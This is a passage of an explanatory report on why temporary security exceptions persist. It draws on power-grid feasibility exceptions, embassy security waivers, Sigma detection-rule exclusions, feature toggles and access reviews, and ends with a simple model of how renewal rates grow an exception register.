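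FERC decided the matter on 19 March 2026, in Order No. 919. It accepted the 11 standards and the new phrase, and it did not ask NERC to create another approval process. But FERC directed NERC to do three things:

1. NERC must write clear criteria for when an operator may use the exception and what it must document, and these must state the obligation to provide an alternative safeguard.
2. Operators that use the exception must report it to NERC or their regional organisation, with the requirement concerned, the reason and the safeguard.
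3. NERC must send FERC an annual report with anonymous, combined figures.

Portland General Electric, a utility in Oregon, had proposed something similar to the second point, in which operators would report their exceptions without waiting for permission. NERC may collect less detail about the old exceptions than about new ones, because FERC considers the old ones well understood.

The compromise is reasonable if prior approval mainly caught clerical errors. Operators will spend less time on forms, and FERC will still be able to see whether the number of exceptions suddenly grows. But an operator that knows it must justify an exception to an outsider may replace the device instead, or may never ask. Such cases are not counted as refusals, so nobody can tell from NERC's reports how many exceptions the old process prevented in this way.

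The order covers how exceptions end in much less detail. In 2008 FERC wanted a timeline for eliminating each one. The new annual report must at least give the number of operators with exceptions, the number of exceptions in force compared with the previous period, the requirements they concern, and the types of equipment and safeguards. It need not include expiry dates or terminations, although FERC had asked for figures on expiry dates in 2013. Comparing yearly totals will not replace this information, because the total stayed at 329 between 2023 and 2024 while dozens of exceptions began or ended. NERC could still collect it, since FERC allows NERC to add anything it finds useful.

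MISO proposed that NERC keep a central catalogue of equipment that cannot meet particular requirements, with the accepted safeguards for each, partly so that operators could retire an exception once better equipment existed. FERC declined to adopt any specific proposal and left the design to NERC.

FERC also no longer treats the exceptions as temporary. It accepted the industry's argument that some new technology will need exceptions, as old equipment does, and that forcing a security function onto an old system could stop it from working with other systems. On that view, a permanent exception process is part of the standards.

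The order takes effect 60 days after it is published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The new wording becomes mandatory on the first day of the first calendar quarter that begins at least 24 months later, probably no earlier than 1 July 2028. Operators may switch sooner, at 6, 12 or 18 months after the order takes effect, and NERC must have its criteria ready by the first of those dates. The first annual report is due a year after the standards become mandatory, so national figures on the new exceptions may not be available until 2029. After three reports, FERC is willing to reconsider how often it needs them.

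NERC wrote in 2024 that there will be no technical feasibility exceptions once the revised standards are in force. As in 2016, the exceptions will disappear from the count because the rule has changed, though many of the devices they covered will still be running.

### Embassies

The State Department's buildings abroad must meet two sets of physical security rules. A 1999 law requires a new diplomatic site to bring together all US government staff at the post, except those under a military commander, and to have 100 feet of clear space around the building. An interagency board sets further standards, which vary by building type and threat level. The department grants "waivers" from the law and "exceptions" from the board's standards through similar procedures.

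In January 2013, the State Department office responsible for security exceptions was not tracking them adequately, according to *Review of Overseas Security Policy Board Exceptions* (Geisel, 2013). Geisel, then the department's deputy inspector general, recommended procedures for reporting the status of each exception and whether the post was complying with it. His office also wanted every embassy to certify in writing each year that it had requested all the exceptions it needed. The department replied that it was building a worldwide database, according to the Washington Guardian (2013).

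In 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found similar weaknesses in the State Department's process for waivers and exceptions. Its auditors visited ten high-threat locations and found that the department sometimes failed to document the exceptions it granted, according to Government Executive's *State Department Not Consistent in Bolstering Embassy Security* (2014). A year later GAO reviewed the homes of embassy staff and found that more than half did not meet all the standards and had no exception, according to its report *Diplomatic Security*. The department agreed to develop procedures to ensure that every residence either met the standards or had an exception on file.

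These audits were about missing records. An exception that nobody has written down cannot expire, and an auditor cannot count it as overdue.

The most detailed audit came ten years later. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security's Physical Security Waivers and Exceptions* (2024) covered all requests from overseas posts between January 2018 and December 2023, of which the department approved 86. By then the department had a tracking system, standard forms, a written procedure and a coordinator, and the average approval time had fallen from 416 working days for requests made in 2018 to 66 for those made in 2023.

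The improvement did not extend beyond approval. Each approved request included a plan of compensating controls that the embassy had to carry out, but the department had no formal way to verify that it did. Staff in Washington told the inspectors that they knew a safeguard was in place only if the embassy's security officer reported it or a colleague happened to see it on a visit. Some staff checked on their own initiative, using a yearly "score card". The office used to review every post's safeguards annually, but it last did so before the Covid-19 pandemic, under earlier management.

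The department accepted the risk of each building on the assumption that the embassy would take certain steps, but did not check whether it had. This is arguably a worse weakness than the one on the power grid, where inspectors do examine the compensating controls. The department agreed to introduce checks and expected to finish doing so by 1 January 2025.

The inspectors did not count expired exceptions, and such a count would have been hard to interpret because of how the department uses exceptions. When a building falls short of the standards, officials decide whether upgrading it is feasible. If it is, the building joins a ranked list of projects awaiting money, and the embassy adopts interim safeguards until the work is done. If it is not, the embassy requests an exception and adopts permanent safeguards. So the exceptions on file are largely for buildings that nobody expects to bring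 up to standard, while buildings that fall short only until they are upgraded may have no exception.

Inspectors reviewed seven of their own earlier reports, which contained at least 14 recommendations about physical security deficiencies at different posts. They could not find an approved exception for any of the deficiencies. Staff said that a deficiency already in the database would be fixed in a future upgrade or a new building, and that an embassy could choose whether to seek an exception in the meantime. The department's written rules gave embassies no such choice, and the department agreed to clarify them.

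An upgrade depends on the building's place in the queue for money, which may change, so a building without an exception can wait for years with only a database entry. To request an exception, the embassy would at least have had to set out the risk and get the agreement of its ambassador and of senior officials in Washington. The staff's view is still understandable, because an exception for a building that is due for an upgrade looks like unnecessary paperwork, particularly when approval used to take more than a year.

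Government Executive reported that GAO auditors found in 2014 that the department had no process for re-evaluating the risk to interim and temporary facilities that had been in use longer than anticipated.

Offices that the department already occupied before July 1991 do not have to meet the board's standards or obtain an exception. If the department rents the building, this exemption ends when it signs a new lease, because the building then counts as newly acquired and must meet the standards or obtain an exception. For a building that the department owns, the exemption has no end date, and officials consider upgrading the building only when they plan a major renovation.

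## Do exceptions written into software get removed?

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 87 per cent of exclusions last at least three years in the one public collection of detection rules where researchers have measured this. Their data are much better than NERC's yearly totals because programmers keep their work in version control, which saves every change with its date and author. Researchers can therefore find when somebody added an exclusion and when, if ever, somebody removed it.

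But hardly any of these exclusions had an end date. Developers of some other software do plan to remove certain temporary code, and they remove most of it, though often late.

### Detection rules and their exclusions

Computers write a log record whenever a program starts, a user logs in or a file changes. A detection rule continually searches these records and raises an alert for an analyst to examine for each match. For example, one rule matches any record of the Windows tool certutil running with the "encode" option, which a thief can use to disguise data before sending it out.

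The rule belongs to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules contributed by practitioners from many organisations. They write the rules in a common format called Sigma, and other software translates them for each organisation's monitoring product. Many commercial and free products use the collection, so an exclusion that solves one contributor's problem can reach organisations that never had the problem.

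False alarms are the usual reason for an exclusion. One monitoring centre that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01 per cent were real attacks, and 49 per cent correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason. A maintainer could delete a noisy rule, but would lose the real alerts too. Rewriting the rule takes time and may be impossible if nothing in the log record distinguishes an attack from ordinary work. It is much easier to keep the rule and add "and not" followed by the harmless case.

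Adding an exception can take a single line. One Sigma rule raises an alert when a program reads the memory of LSASS, the part of Windows that holds login credentials. The rule already listed some programs to ignore, and in November 2021 a maintainer added taskhostw.exe, a standard Windows program. The maintainer changed nothing else in the file, not even the date of last modification.

### Counting additions and withdrawals

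Dhananjeyan and Kumaran used rule histories from Long and Evans (2026), *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*. Of the 4,204 Sigma rules in that data, 2,355 were revised at least once in a way that changed what they match. The data contains 8,234 such revisions between December 2016 and April 2026.

Maintainers do not label a revision as adding an exclusion, so Dhananjeyan and Kumaran wrote a fixed test that compares the rule before and after. The test counts three things:

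- E, the number of conditions that exclude records
- V, the number of separate values in those conditions, such as program names
- S, the number of conditions that select records in the first place

A revision counts as an added exclusion if S does not rise and either E rises, or E stays the same and V rises. Including V covers cases like taskhostw.exe, where a list grew but the number of conditions did not. Requiring that S not rise leaves out revisions that broaden a rule. In one such revision, a maintainer extended a rule to another type of event and added an exclusion only to make the extension usable. The rule then had one more exclusion but raised alerts on more events. A revision counts as a withdrawal if the exclusions shrink and S does not rise.

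By this test, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. In 503 of the additions, or 31 per cent, they only added another value to an existing list. Long and Evans had compared the rules' structure, a method that does not detect these additions.

The imbalance is spread across many rules. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended with more than they started with and 37 with fewer. The growth of the collection doesn't explain the imbalance either, since the average number of exclusions per rule rose from under 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026. Maintainers also keep adding exclusions to established rules. The median rule was 492 days old when it received one.

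The first author, Dhananjeyan, checked the test by labelling 120 revisions by hand. Dhananjeyan could decide 58 of those the test had flagged as additions and confirmed 48, a precision of 0.83 (plausible range 0.71 to 0.90). At that rate, about 1,360 of the 1,642 additions are real, and the ratio would be nearer 4.5 to 1. Another 27 of the 120 revisions could not be decided from the change alone. Dhananjeyan discussed 15 of them with an AI assistant, but no second person labelled any, so nobody knows how far another expert would agree.

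Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that the test catches 91 per cent of additions, but this figure is less certain. For the largest group, the 5,861 revisions where the test found no change in the exclusions, the estimate depends on 13 labelled examples, none of which was an addition. If one in ten of the 5,861 had added an exclusion, a sample of 13 would contain no additions about a quarter of the time. The hand check also covered only additions, so it gives no error rate for the 304 withdrawals.

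The descriptions that maintainers wrote at the time offer some independent support, because the test did not use them. Where the researchers could match an added exclusion to a single description, 31 per cent of the descriptions mentioned a false alarm, noise or something similar, compared with 3 per cent for revisions that neither added nor removed an exclusion.

### Why the 114.5-hour figure misleads

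Taken alone, an earlier figure from Long and Evans could easily give nearly the opposite impression, that maintainers correct a bad exclusion within a week. They found 383 cases in which a maintainer changed the structure of a Sigma rule and the next revision changed it back. The median time to restore the old structure was 114.5 hours, just under five days, and 45 per cent of the reversals came within a day.

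The figure covers only changes that somebody reversed in the next revision, and only 216 of the 2,355 rules had any such reversals. It leaves out, for example, an exclusion that a maintainer added in 2021 and nobody has touched since, so it is not a reliable estimate of how long exclusions usually last.

Many of the reversals probably had nothing to do with exclusions either, because Long and Evans counted structural changes of every kind. They also studied a second collection, published by the software company Splunk. One Splunk rule, about access keys for Amazon's cloud service, went back and forth nine times, mostly because its maintainers switched between different ways of writing the same condition. One of the nine was probably a typing error.

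### How long an exclusion lasts

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran used survival analysis to account for exclusions that nobody had removed by the time the data ended. Medical researchers use the same methods when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. If an exclusion was added 18 months before the data end and is still in force, it has lasted at least 18 months, but its final lifetime is unknown. Leaving out such exclusions would make the average lifetime look shorter than it is, and treating them as permanent would make it look longer.

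They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each exclusion for as long as the data cover it. Suppose a collection has ten exclusions and maintainers remove two in the first year, so 80 per cent survive that year. Four of the remaining eight were added exactly a year before the data end, so they drop out of the calculation at that point. Maintainers remove one of the other four during the second year, so 75 per cent survive it. The estimated share that lasts two years is 0.80 × 0.75, or 60 per cent. Counting the seven exclusions still in force would give 70 per cent, which is too high because four of them have been observed for only one year.

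Of the 1,584 Sigma exclusions with a measurable lifetime, 1,381 were still in force in April 2026. The estimated shares that last are:

| Time since the exclusion was added | Still in force |
|---|---|
| One month | 96.6% |
| Six months | 93.3% |
| One year | 89.9% |
| Three years | 86.7% |

The exclusions have no median lifetime, because the share still in force never falls to one half. Of the 203 removals, 52 per cent came within six months and 76 per cent within a year, and almost none came after two years. Among exclusions that lasted one year, about 96 per cent were still in force two years later. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that a record covered by an exclusion raises no alert, so nothing prompts anyone to review the exclusion.

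These percentages may be slightly too high, but the method can also miss removals. The researchers treat an exclusion as removed once the rule's counts of excluding conditions and values fall back to their levels before the addition. They argue that this can only overstate removals, since withdrawing another exclusion from the same rule also lowers the counts. But suppose a rule has no exclusions, gains one for a backup program, and later gains two more in a single revision. If a maintainer then withdraws the first, the count drops from three to two. The method records no removal because the count has not returned to zero or one, the levels before each addition.

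The error is probably small. There were 304 withdrawals and 1,642 additions, so even if each withdrawal had undone a different addition, 81 per cent would remain. This is only a rough check, because one withdrawal can undo several additions.

### The "Program Files" exclusion

One rule in the collection raises an alert when a program loads vss_ps.dll, a component that Windows uses to manage shadow copies. Shadow copies are snapshots from which a user can restore lost files. Backup software loads the component every day, and ransomware tampers with shadow copies just before it encrypts a victim's files.

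For 15 months, maintainers excluded only particular programs from the rule. Then, on 31 October 2022, they excluded whole folders, including the two "Program Files" folders where Windows normally keeps installed software. According to a comment in the rule, anyone who uses it should replace the folder with the exact applications that need the component, such as their backup software. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran call the exclusion a placeholder, but it was unchanged about three and a half years later. An attacker with the elevated rights needed to write to those folders can run any program from there without triggering this alert.

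The comment is for the organisations that use the rule, and the maintainers cannot know which backup software each one runs. The public version could stay broad forever even if every user had narrowed their own copy, and SigmaHQ has no record of what users did. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran believe that few organisations read the changes they import, which seems likely, but they did not measure it.

Maintainers have added 27 exclusions to the rule, and 24 are still in force. They only rewrote the other three in a slightly different form, so those did not really end either.

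### Exclusions with nothing behind them

An exclusion matters more if no other rule covers the same kind of attack. SigmaHQ's contributors label their rules with techniques from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The rules cover 329 techniques, and 84 of these have only one rule each. Ideally, maintainers would reconsider the exclusions on those rules first.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found no sign that exclusions were more likely to be removed when they applied to the only rule covering a technique. Of 71 such exclusions, 63 (89 per cent) were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86 per cent) where other rules covered the same technique. The p-value was 0.49, so if there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time.

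The researchers conclude that the process takes no account of the consequences. Eight removals are too few to support that conclusion, because with such a small group the study could have missed a fairly large difference. The contributors' labels are also sometimes wrong, and an organisation may have other tools that detect the technique.

Of the 5,336 file names and folder paths in the exclusions, an attacker's program could match 64 per cent without special rights, just by using the right file name. Another 33 per cent refer to protected folders. Some exclusions also require a second condition, so matching the file name would not always be enough.

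### Were the exclusions supposed to end?

Of the exclusions, 86.7 per cent last, but the share that should have been removed is unknown because it depends on what each organisation runs on its computers. An old exclusion can still be needed. For example, the one for Microsoft's Defender is correct for as long as Defender's upgrades remove and re-create the tasks it covers, which may be as long as the product exists.

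The study is also a preprint and covers one public collection. Companies keep their own detection rules secret because an attacker could use them to learn what the company cannot detect. A company that tunes its rules to a single network might review them more or less often than volunteers do.

The Sigma data don't show how many old exceptions are still needed, or whether people remove things more reliably when they planned to from the start. Other kinds of software records help with both questions.

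### Suppressed warnings

A static analyser is a program that reads source code and warns of likely mistakes or breaches of coding rules. Developers can silence a particular warning by adding a comment to the code. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, counted 7,357 such suppressions in 46 Python projects. Only 0.5 per cent concerned security, and more than a third concerned conventions such as naming.

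Developers did not generally intend these suppressions to be temporary. Many dealt with false alarms or with a project's own coding style, and such suppressions can properly stay as long as the code does. The researchers ran the analyser to see which comments still silenced a warning, a check that is impossible with the Sigma rules. In the ten projects they studied in detail, 952 of 1,873 suppressions, or 51 per cent, silenced nothing. For example, a developer may rename a piece of code that broke a naming convention and forget to delete the comment that suppressed the warning.

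The proportion was above zero in every project but ranged from 3 of 104 suppressions to 136 of 138, so the average depends heavily on which projects were chosen.

A leftover suppression can also silence a warning that nobody has seen. Hu and colleagues followed 1,537 suppressions over time and found 59 that later silenced more warnings than before, at least 184 in total. Six of the 59 suppressions had silenced nothing until then.

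As with the Sigma exclusions, developers who removed a suppression usually did so early, but some suppressions stayed for more than eight years. The number of suppressions in a project sometimes fell suddenly. In one project, it dropped from 530 to 230 when developers deleted 199 files and the suppressions in them. Many power grid exceptions ended similarly, when operators replaced old equipment for other reasons.

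### Feature switches

A feature switch is a setting in a program that turns a feature on or off. Developers use switches to ship unfinished work without showing it to users, then to try it on a few people. Once the feature is stable, they are supposed to delete the switch. This kind of switch has a planned end, unlike most exclusions, though it is not a security exception. Other switches are permanent by design, such as "kill switches" for turning off a feature that causes problems.

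*Feature toggles* (Rahman, Querel and colleagues, 2016) examined an early example, the feature switches in Google's Chrome browser. Half of them outlasted 12 releases, according to the summary in *On the Removal of Feature Toggles* (Hoyos, Abdalkareem and colleagues, 2021). Of the switches meant to be short-lived, 53 per cent stayed for more than ten releases, which was well over a year at Chrome's pace. The number of switches grew steadily except when Google ran a campaign to remove them.

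Hoyos and colleagues studied 12 Python projects and found that developers removed 75 per cent of the code belonging to switches within 49 weeks. They also mention that in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital reused an old switch, deployed the code behind it incorrectly, and lost about $460 million.

*Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) has the best figures on switches that were clearly meant to be removed. It covers Kubernetes, which manages software across many computers, and GitLab's development platform. GitLab instructs developers in its documentation to remove a switch once the feature is stable. In Kubernetes, a comment next to a switch may name the release in which to remove it.

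Developers had removed 74 per cent of the Kubernetes switches and 88 per cent of GitLab's by August 2025. The Kubernetes figure is probably too high, because when developers only rewrote switches or put them in alphabetical order, the counting method recorded them as removed and added again. About 112 of these miscounts came from a single day in April 2022.

Tërnava also used the Kaplan–Meier method, so the lifetimes are comparable with those of the Sigma exclusions. The median lifetime was 185 days in GitLab and 734 days in Kubernetes. GitLab publishes a release every month and Kubernetes about every four months, so both medians are roughly six releases long. The developers may therefore be following the release schedule more than the calendar.

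Some switches have still become permanent in practice. Eight in Kubernetes and 25 in GitLab have already lasted longer than any switch that developers have removed from the same program. One of the Kubernetes switches has guarded an experimental feature since 2019. Developers also add switches to both programs faster than they remove them. GitLab's developers remove a larger share than Kubernetes developers do, but they add so many that the total grows by about 79 a year, compared with 13 in Kubernetes. Researchers have identified 17 practices for managing switches, and teams elsewhere use the clean-up practices least, according to *An Extended Model of Software Configuration* (2022).

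### Comments that admit a temporary fix

Programmers sometimes leave a comment such as "fix this later" beside code they know to be inadequate. Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt. It resembles a temporary exception because the programmer has written that the code should change, though usually without giving a date.

The results differ widely between projects. *FIXME* (2022) summarises two older studies, in which developers had removed 26 to 64 per cent of the comments in one set of projects and 41 to 91 per cent in another. *Wait For It* (2019) gives the median life of a comment in the second set as 18 to 172 days, depending on the project, and adds that the person who removed a comment had often written it. (*FIXME* gives almost the same numbers but calls them averages.) Like the 114.5 hours, these lifetimes cover only comments that were removed, not those that remain.

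### Does a planned end make the difference?

| Record | Meant to be temporary? | How many ended | How long they last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma exclusions (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran) | Rarely stated | 203 of 1,584 | 90% last at least a year |
| Suppressed warnings (Hu and colleagues) | Mostly not | No overall figure | From days to over eight years |
| Chrome switches (Rahman and colleagues) | Some | No overall figure | Half outlasted 12 releases |
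| Kubernetes switches (Tërnava) | Yes | 448 of 603 | Median 734 days |
| GitLab switches (Tërnava) | Yes | 3,038 of 3,442 | Median 185 days |
| Comments admitting a stopgap (*FIXME*) | Usually | 26% to 91%, by project | Known only for removed comments |

More than half of GitLab's switches are gone within a year, compared with about a tenth of the Sigma exclusions. The switches' planned end may be part of the reason. An old switch also makes work for the people who could remove it, because they have to read around it and test the program with it on and off, while an old exclusion makes no work for the maintainer and keeps false alarms away. Removing a switch is also fairly safe once the feature has become standard, whereas removing an exclusion could bring back thousands of alerts. Nobody has tested these explanations by comparing similar exclusions with and without an end date.

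Firewall rules would be the closest comparison for the imaginary company's finance server, because administrators often change a firewall for a particular job, intending to change it back. Companies keep these rules as private as their detection rules, and it is hard to find good public figures on how long temporary ones last. Anyone measuring this will need to check what each rule covers, because many firewalls let an administrator apply one rule to a named group of addresses and add to the group later, much as the maintainer added taskhostw.exe to an existing list. If somebody added an accountant's home computer to the group allowed to reach the finance server, the number of firewall rules would stay the same.

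## Why does a temporary exception outlast its purpose?

An exception that causes no trouble stays until somebody bothers to remove it, and the people involved usually have more reason to leave it alone than to end it. Researchers have tested a few of the likely causes, though often in other settings such as patent offices and subscription services, and the rest are plausible guesses. A moderate rise in the renewal rate can make an exception register several times longer.

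### Nobody's job

The finance director asked for her exception because she needed it in December, but by late January nobody needed it to end. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran describe the same imbalance among the maintainers of detection rules. Someone has the job of stopping false alarms when they appear, but nobody is assigned to remove the exclusion later.

An exception takes more work to remove than to add. Many mature Sigma detection rules ignore events that match any block whose name starts with a given prefix, so a maintainer can add an exclusion by writing one more block. To remove it, the maintainer has to find out what it was for, whether the original problem still exists, and whether anything now depends on it.

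Maintainers add exclusions far more often than they withdraw them. That fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers measured edits, not who felt responsible for them. The maintainers do clean up other things thoroughly, and in April 2026 they updated the ATT&CK labels across the whole collection in a single change. But relabelling is largely mechanical, while each exclusion needs a separate judgement.

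Writing a task down doesn't give it an owner. In September 2024, a maintainer noted in a Linux alert rule that one of its search terms could match many programs, and suggested fine-tuning it. The note concerned an overly broad alert rather than an exclusion, but it was addressed to nobody in particular, and nobody had acted on it by the time Dhananjeyan and Kumaran wrote about it.

### The outage and the breach

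If the administrator takes the finance server off the hold list and the patch breaks the accounting software, he will hear about it within the hour. If he leaves the server on hold, probably nothing will happen.

*Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about the periodic reviews in which managers check who may use which systems and remove rights that people no longer need. A manager who wrongly removes a right finds out quickly and takes the blame alone. If the manager wrongly keeps one, there is no immediate effect, and the manager shares responsibility with everyone who approved it earlier.

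An administrator can have a strong incentive to leave a hold in place, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose lifting the hold has a 5 per cent chance of causing an outage, leaving it has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a breach each year, and a breach would be ten times as bad for him personally as an outage. If an outage counts as a loss of 1, his expected loss is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 from lifting the hold and 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 from leaving it for a year. Lifting it is the safer choice for him only if he expects to stay in the job for more than five years.

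This explains why a sensible person might leave an exception alone, but it is conjecture because Baumer and colleagues did not measure how organisations assign blame.

### Keeping what is already there

People also tend to keep existing arrangements even when nobody would blame them for a change. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) found this tendency in a series of experiments and in university teachers' choices of health and retirement plans. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a replication with two online experiments, each with just over 300 Americans, found the effect in three of the four scenarios it repeated.

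Baumer and colleagues ran an experiment much closer to a security exception. They asked 102 people, mostly students of business informatics and IT security, to play the manager of an imaginary marketing department and review 160 access rights. A document described each team's work, from which a careful reader could tell that 80 of the rights were needed and 80 were not. The software preselected "keep" for one third of the participants, "remove" for another third, and nothing for the rest.

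With nothing preselected, participants kept 57.8 per cent of the rights, although only half were needed and no real colleague would have lost anything. Preselecting "keep" barely changed this (58.7 per cent), but preselecting "remove" lowered it to 51.8 per cent. Baumer and colleagues suggest that people already treated the existing rights as the default, so a preselected "keep" added little. They acknowledge that they cannot confirm this from their data.

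Participants who saw "remove" preselected removed more rights, including some that people needed, and were not significantly more accurate. Two participants seem to have made no decisions and just followed the preselected answer, one accepting everything and the other rejecting everything. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the review software, so an independent replication would be useful.

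A default can also prolong an arrangement. Most subscriptions continue until the customer cancels, but when a bank replaces a payment card, the customer has to renew actively. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used data from a large card network and found that cancellations for all ten services studied were much higher in months when cards were replaced than in other months. They estimate that customers' inertia roughly doubles sellers' revenue on average. *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives a range for the increase of 14 to more than 200 per cent.

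This is good evidence that people let unwanted things continue when continuing takes no action. But a subscriber saves money by cancelling, while the finance director pays nothing for her exception and would lose a convenience, so she will probably fill in the renewal form. Required renewal should work better on exceptions their owners have forgotten, such as one for a program the department has since replaced.

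Einav and colleagues modelled the inertia both as inattention and as the effort of switching. An organisation would have to know which it faces, because a reminder helps someone who has forgotten an exception but not someone who finds closing it too much work.

### Long lists

*Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021) studied a quarterly access review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. The company asked 855 reviewers to decide on 71,464 access rights, about 84 each. Reviewers kept 93.9 per cent of the rights, removed 1.2 per cent and made no decision on the rest, according to figures reprinted in Groll's doctoral dissertation (2025).

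Ten experts interviewed by Baumer and colleagues estimated that about 23 per cent of access rights in medium and large organisations are excessive. The gap between 23 and 1.2 per cent suggests that reviewers approve almost anything, although the experts were estimating for organisations in general, and a company that reviews its access rights every three months may already have removed many of the unnecessary ones.

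Groll and colleagues also looked for individual mistakes by training a statistical model on each reviewer's decisions, then having the models vote on other reviewers' decisions. For one large application, this flagged 33 decisions to keep a right, and specialists who knew the company confirmed that 30 were wrong. Some reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly. The 30 cases do not give an error rate, because the researchers had set the method to flag only a few cases and it would miss a mistake that most reviewers make.

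None of this shows that the length of the list caused the approvals. In the experiment by Baumer and colleagues, everyone reviewed the same number of rights, and time spent had no clear relationship with accuracy, apart from six people who finished in six minutes or less. They averaged 77 per cent on the study's accuracy measure, below the 87 per cent they would have scored by keeping every right.

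The US patent office offers a better test of whether overloaded reviewers approve more, because promotion leaves its examiners less time for each application. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) followed individual examiners through their promotions. It found that examiners then scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and that the extra patents were of below-average quality.

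Examiners at a senior grade had a 29 per cent higher grant rate than those at a junior one, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). Frakes and Wasserman argued that doubling examination time would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. But promoted examiners are also more experienced, and Frakes and Wasserman caution that the two effects are very hard to separate.

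A patent examiner who finds no ground for refusal is expected to grant the patent, so an examiner who runs out of time to look for one approves the application. A head of security, by contrast, can refuse an exception because the request is unconvincing. Heads of security are more like patent examiners in organisations where they must explain a refusal in writing but need only sign an approval. Reviewers on the power grid also refused very few requests, but they may have had good reasons to approve the rest.

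### Lost reasons and later dependence

To judge whether an exception is still needed, a reviewer has to know why somebody granted it. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, concluded from interviews that access reviewers need to know people's jobs, their current rights and the history of the access policy. According to Baumer and colleagues, reviewers who lack this knowledge tend to guess and to keep rights that people no longer need.

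Groll and colleagues found a case where two employees had left the company. Their manager marked their access rights for removal, but the system administrator responsible for reviewing four of their other rights kept all four because nobody had told him the employees had left.

Something similar probably happens when the head of security or the administrator changes jobs. The successor finds a hold on the finance server and a form that refers to year-end accounts, but cannot tell whether the auditors or the software supplier later gave another reason for the hold. Removing it is riskier for the successor than it would have been for the person who set it. *Wait For It* found that programmers often remove their own comments about temporary fixes, but this may be because they were the ones working on that code. None of these studies compared exceptions whose owner left with those whose owner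 stayed.

An exception may also outlast its purpose because other systems come to depend on it, though the evidence for this is even weaker. Suppose the finance team is allowed to delay an operating system patch until the year-end accounts are finished. In March, it installs a reporting tool that works only with the unpatched version. Long after the accounts are finished, installing the patch would break the tool. There is now a second reason for the exception, which nobody has assessed or approved.

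The detection rules probably have many such hidden dependants. If a SigmaHQ maintainer removed an exclusion for a common backup program, every organisation that imports the rule and runs the program could start receiving false alarms. That risk would be a good reason for caution, but Dhananjeyan and Kumaran did not measure how often it leads maintainers to keep an exclusion.

### The silenced alarm

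The vulnerability scanner no longer reports the finance server's missing patch, so nothing reminds the company of the exception. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran give the same explanation for why exclusions last. They add that a rule with an exclusion still raises alerts about everything else, so it appears to work normally.

They say this explanation fits the data, but they did not measure it. Most of the removals they found came early, as one would expect if only people who had recently added or reviewed an exclusion noticed it. But the pattern would look the same if maintainers quickly corrected the mistaken exclusions and the remaining ones were right. A project could test the explanation by sending some maintainers a monthly count of the records each exclusion had hidden, then checking whether they removed more exclusions than their colleagues did.

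### How renewals fill a register

Most of these causes make renewal more likely, so a simple model can represent their combined effect with a single number. All inputs from here on are invented.

Suppose every exception has a term of T months, and each time one expires, the organisation renews it with probability r. Every exception lasts for at least one term. A share r of them last for a second, r² for a third, and so on. The average number of terms is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r), so:

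mean life = T / (1 − r)

If the organisation grants the same number every month, the register eventually reaches a steady size:

exceptions in force = monthly grants × mean life

This is the library calculation used for the power grid, in reverse. With 20 grants a month and six-month terms, it gives:

| Renewal | Mean life | Exceptions in force | Renewal decisions a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 months | 600 | 100 |
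| 50% | 12 months | 240 | 40 |
| 80%, but only one renewal allowed | 10.8 months | 216 | 20 |

In the last row, every exception lasts six months and 80 per cent last another six, so the mean is 6 + 0.8 × 6 = 10.8 months.

When the renewal rate is already high, a small increase makes the register much larger. If the rate rises from 80 to 90 per cent, the share of exceptions that end at each expiry halves, and the register doubles from 600 to 1,200. To get back to 600 by approving fewer new requests, the organisation would have to refuse half of those it now grants.

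At the 80 per cent rate, reviewers also decide five renewals for every new exception they grant. If they approve more when they are short of time, as the patent examiners seem to, a long register could raise the renewal rate and so grow longer. This is a guess, since nobody has measured this effect for security exceptions.

A register can grow for years without anyone becoming more lenient. Starting from nothing, the register with 80 per cent renewal would hold 216 exceptions after one year, 443 after three and 536 after five. A manager who sees the total rise each year might blame recent decisions when the register is only growing towards a stable size.

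Shorter terms help less than the formula suggests. If the original reasons pass at the same pace, cutting the term from six months to three reduces the mean life only from 30 months to about 28. Fewer reasons will have passed after three months than after six, so the renewal rate rises from 80 per cent to about 89 per cent, the square root of 0.8. The mean life would fall to 15 months only if the renewal rate stayed at 80 per cent.

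### A few exceptions that hardly ever end

Exceptions differ, and an average renewal rate can hide this. Suppose that 16 of the 20 monthly grants are for ordinary delays, which the organisation renews half the time, and four are for obsolete machines, which it renews 95 per cent of the time. The delays last 12 months on average and the machines 120 months, so the register holds:

- 16 × 12 = 192 exceptions for delays
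- 4 × 120 = 480 exceptions for obsolete machines

Machines make up 71 per cent of the total of 672, but only a fifth of the grants. The head of security, who approves new requests, therefore mostly handles short delays, while an auditor who opens the register mostly finds old machines.

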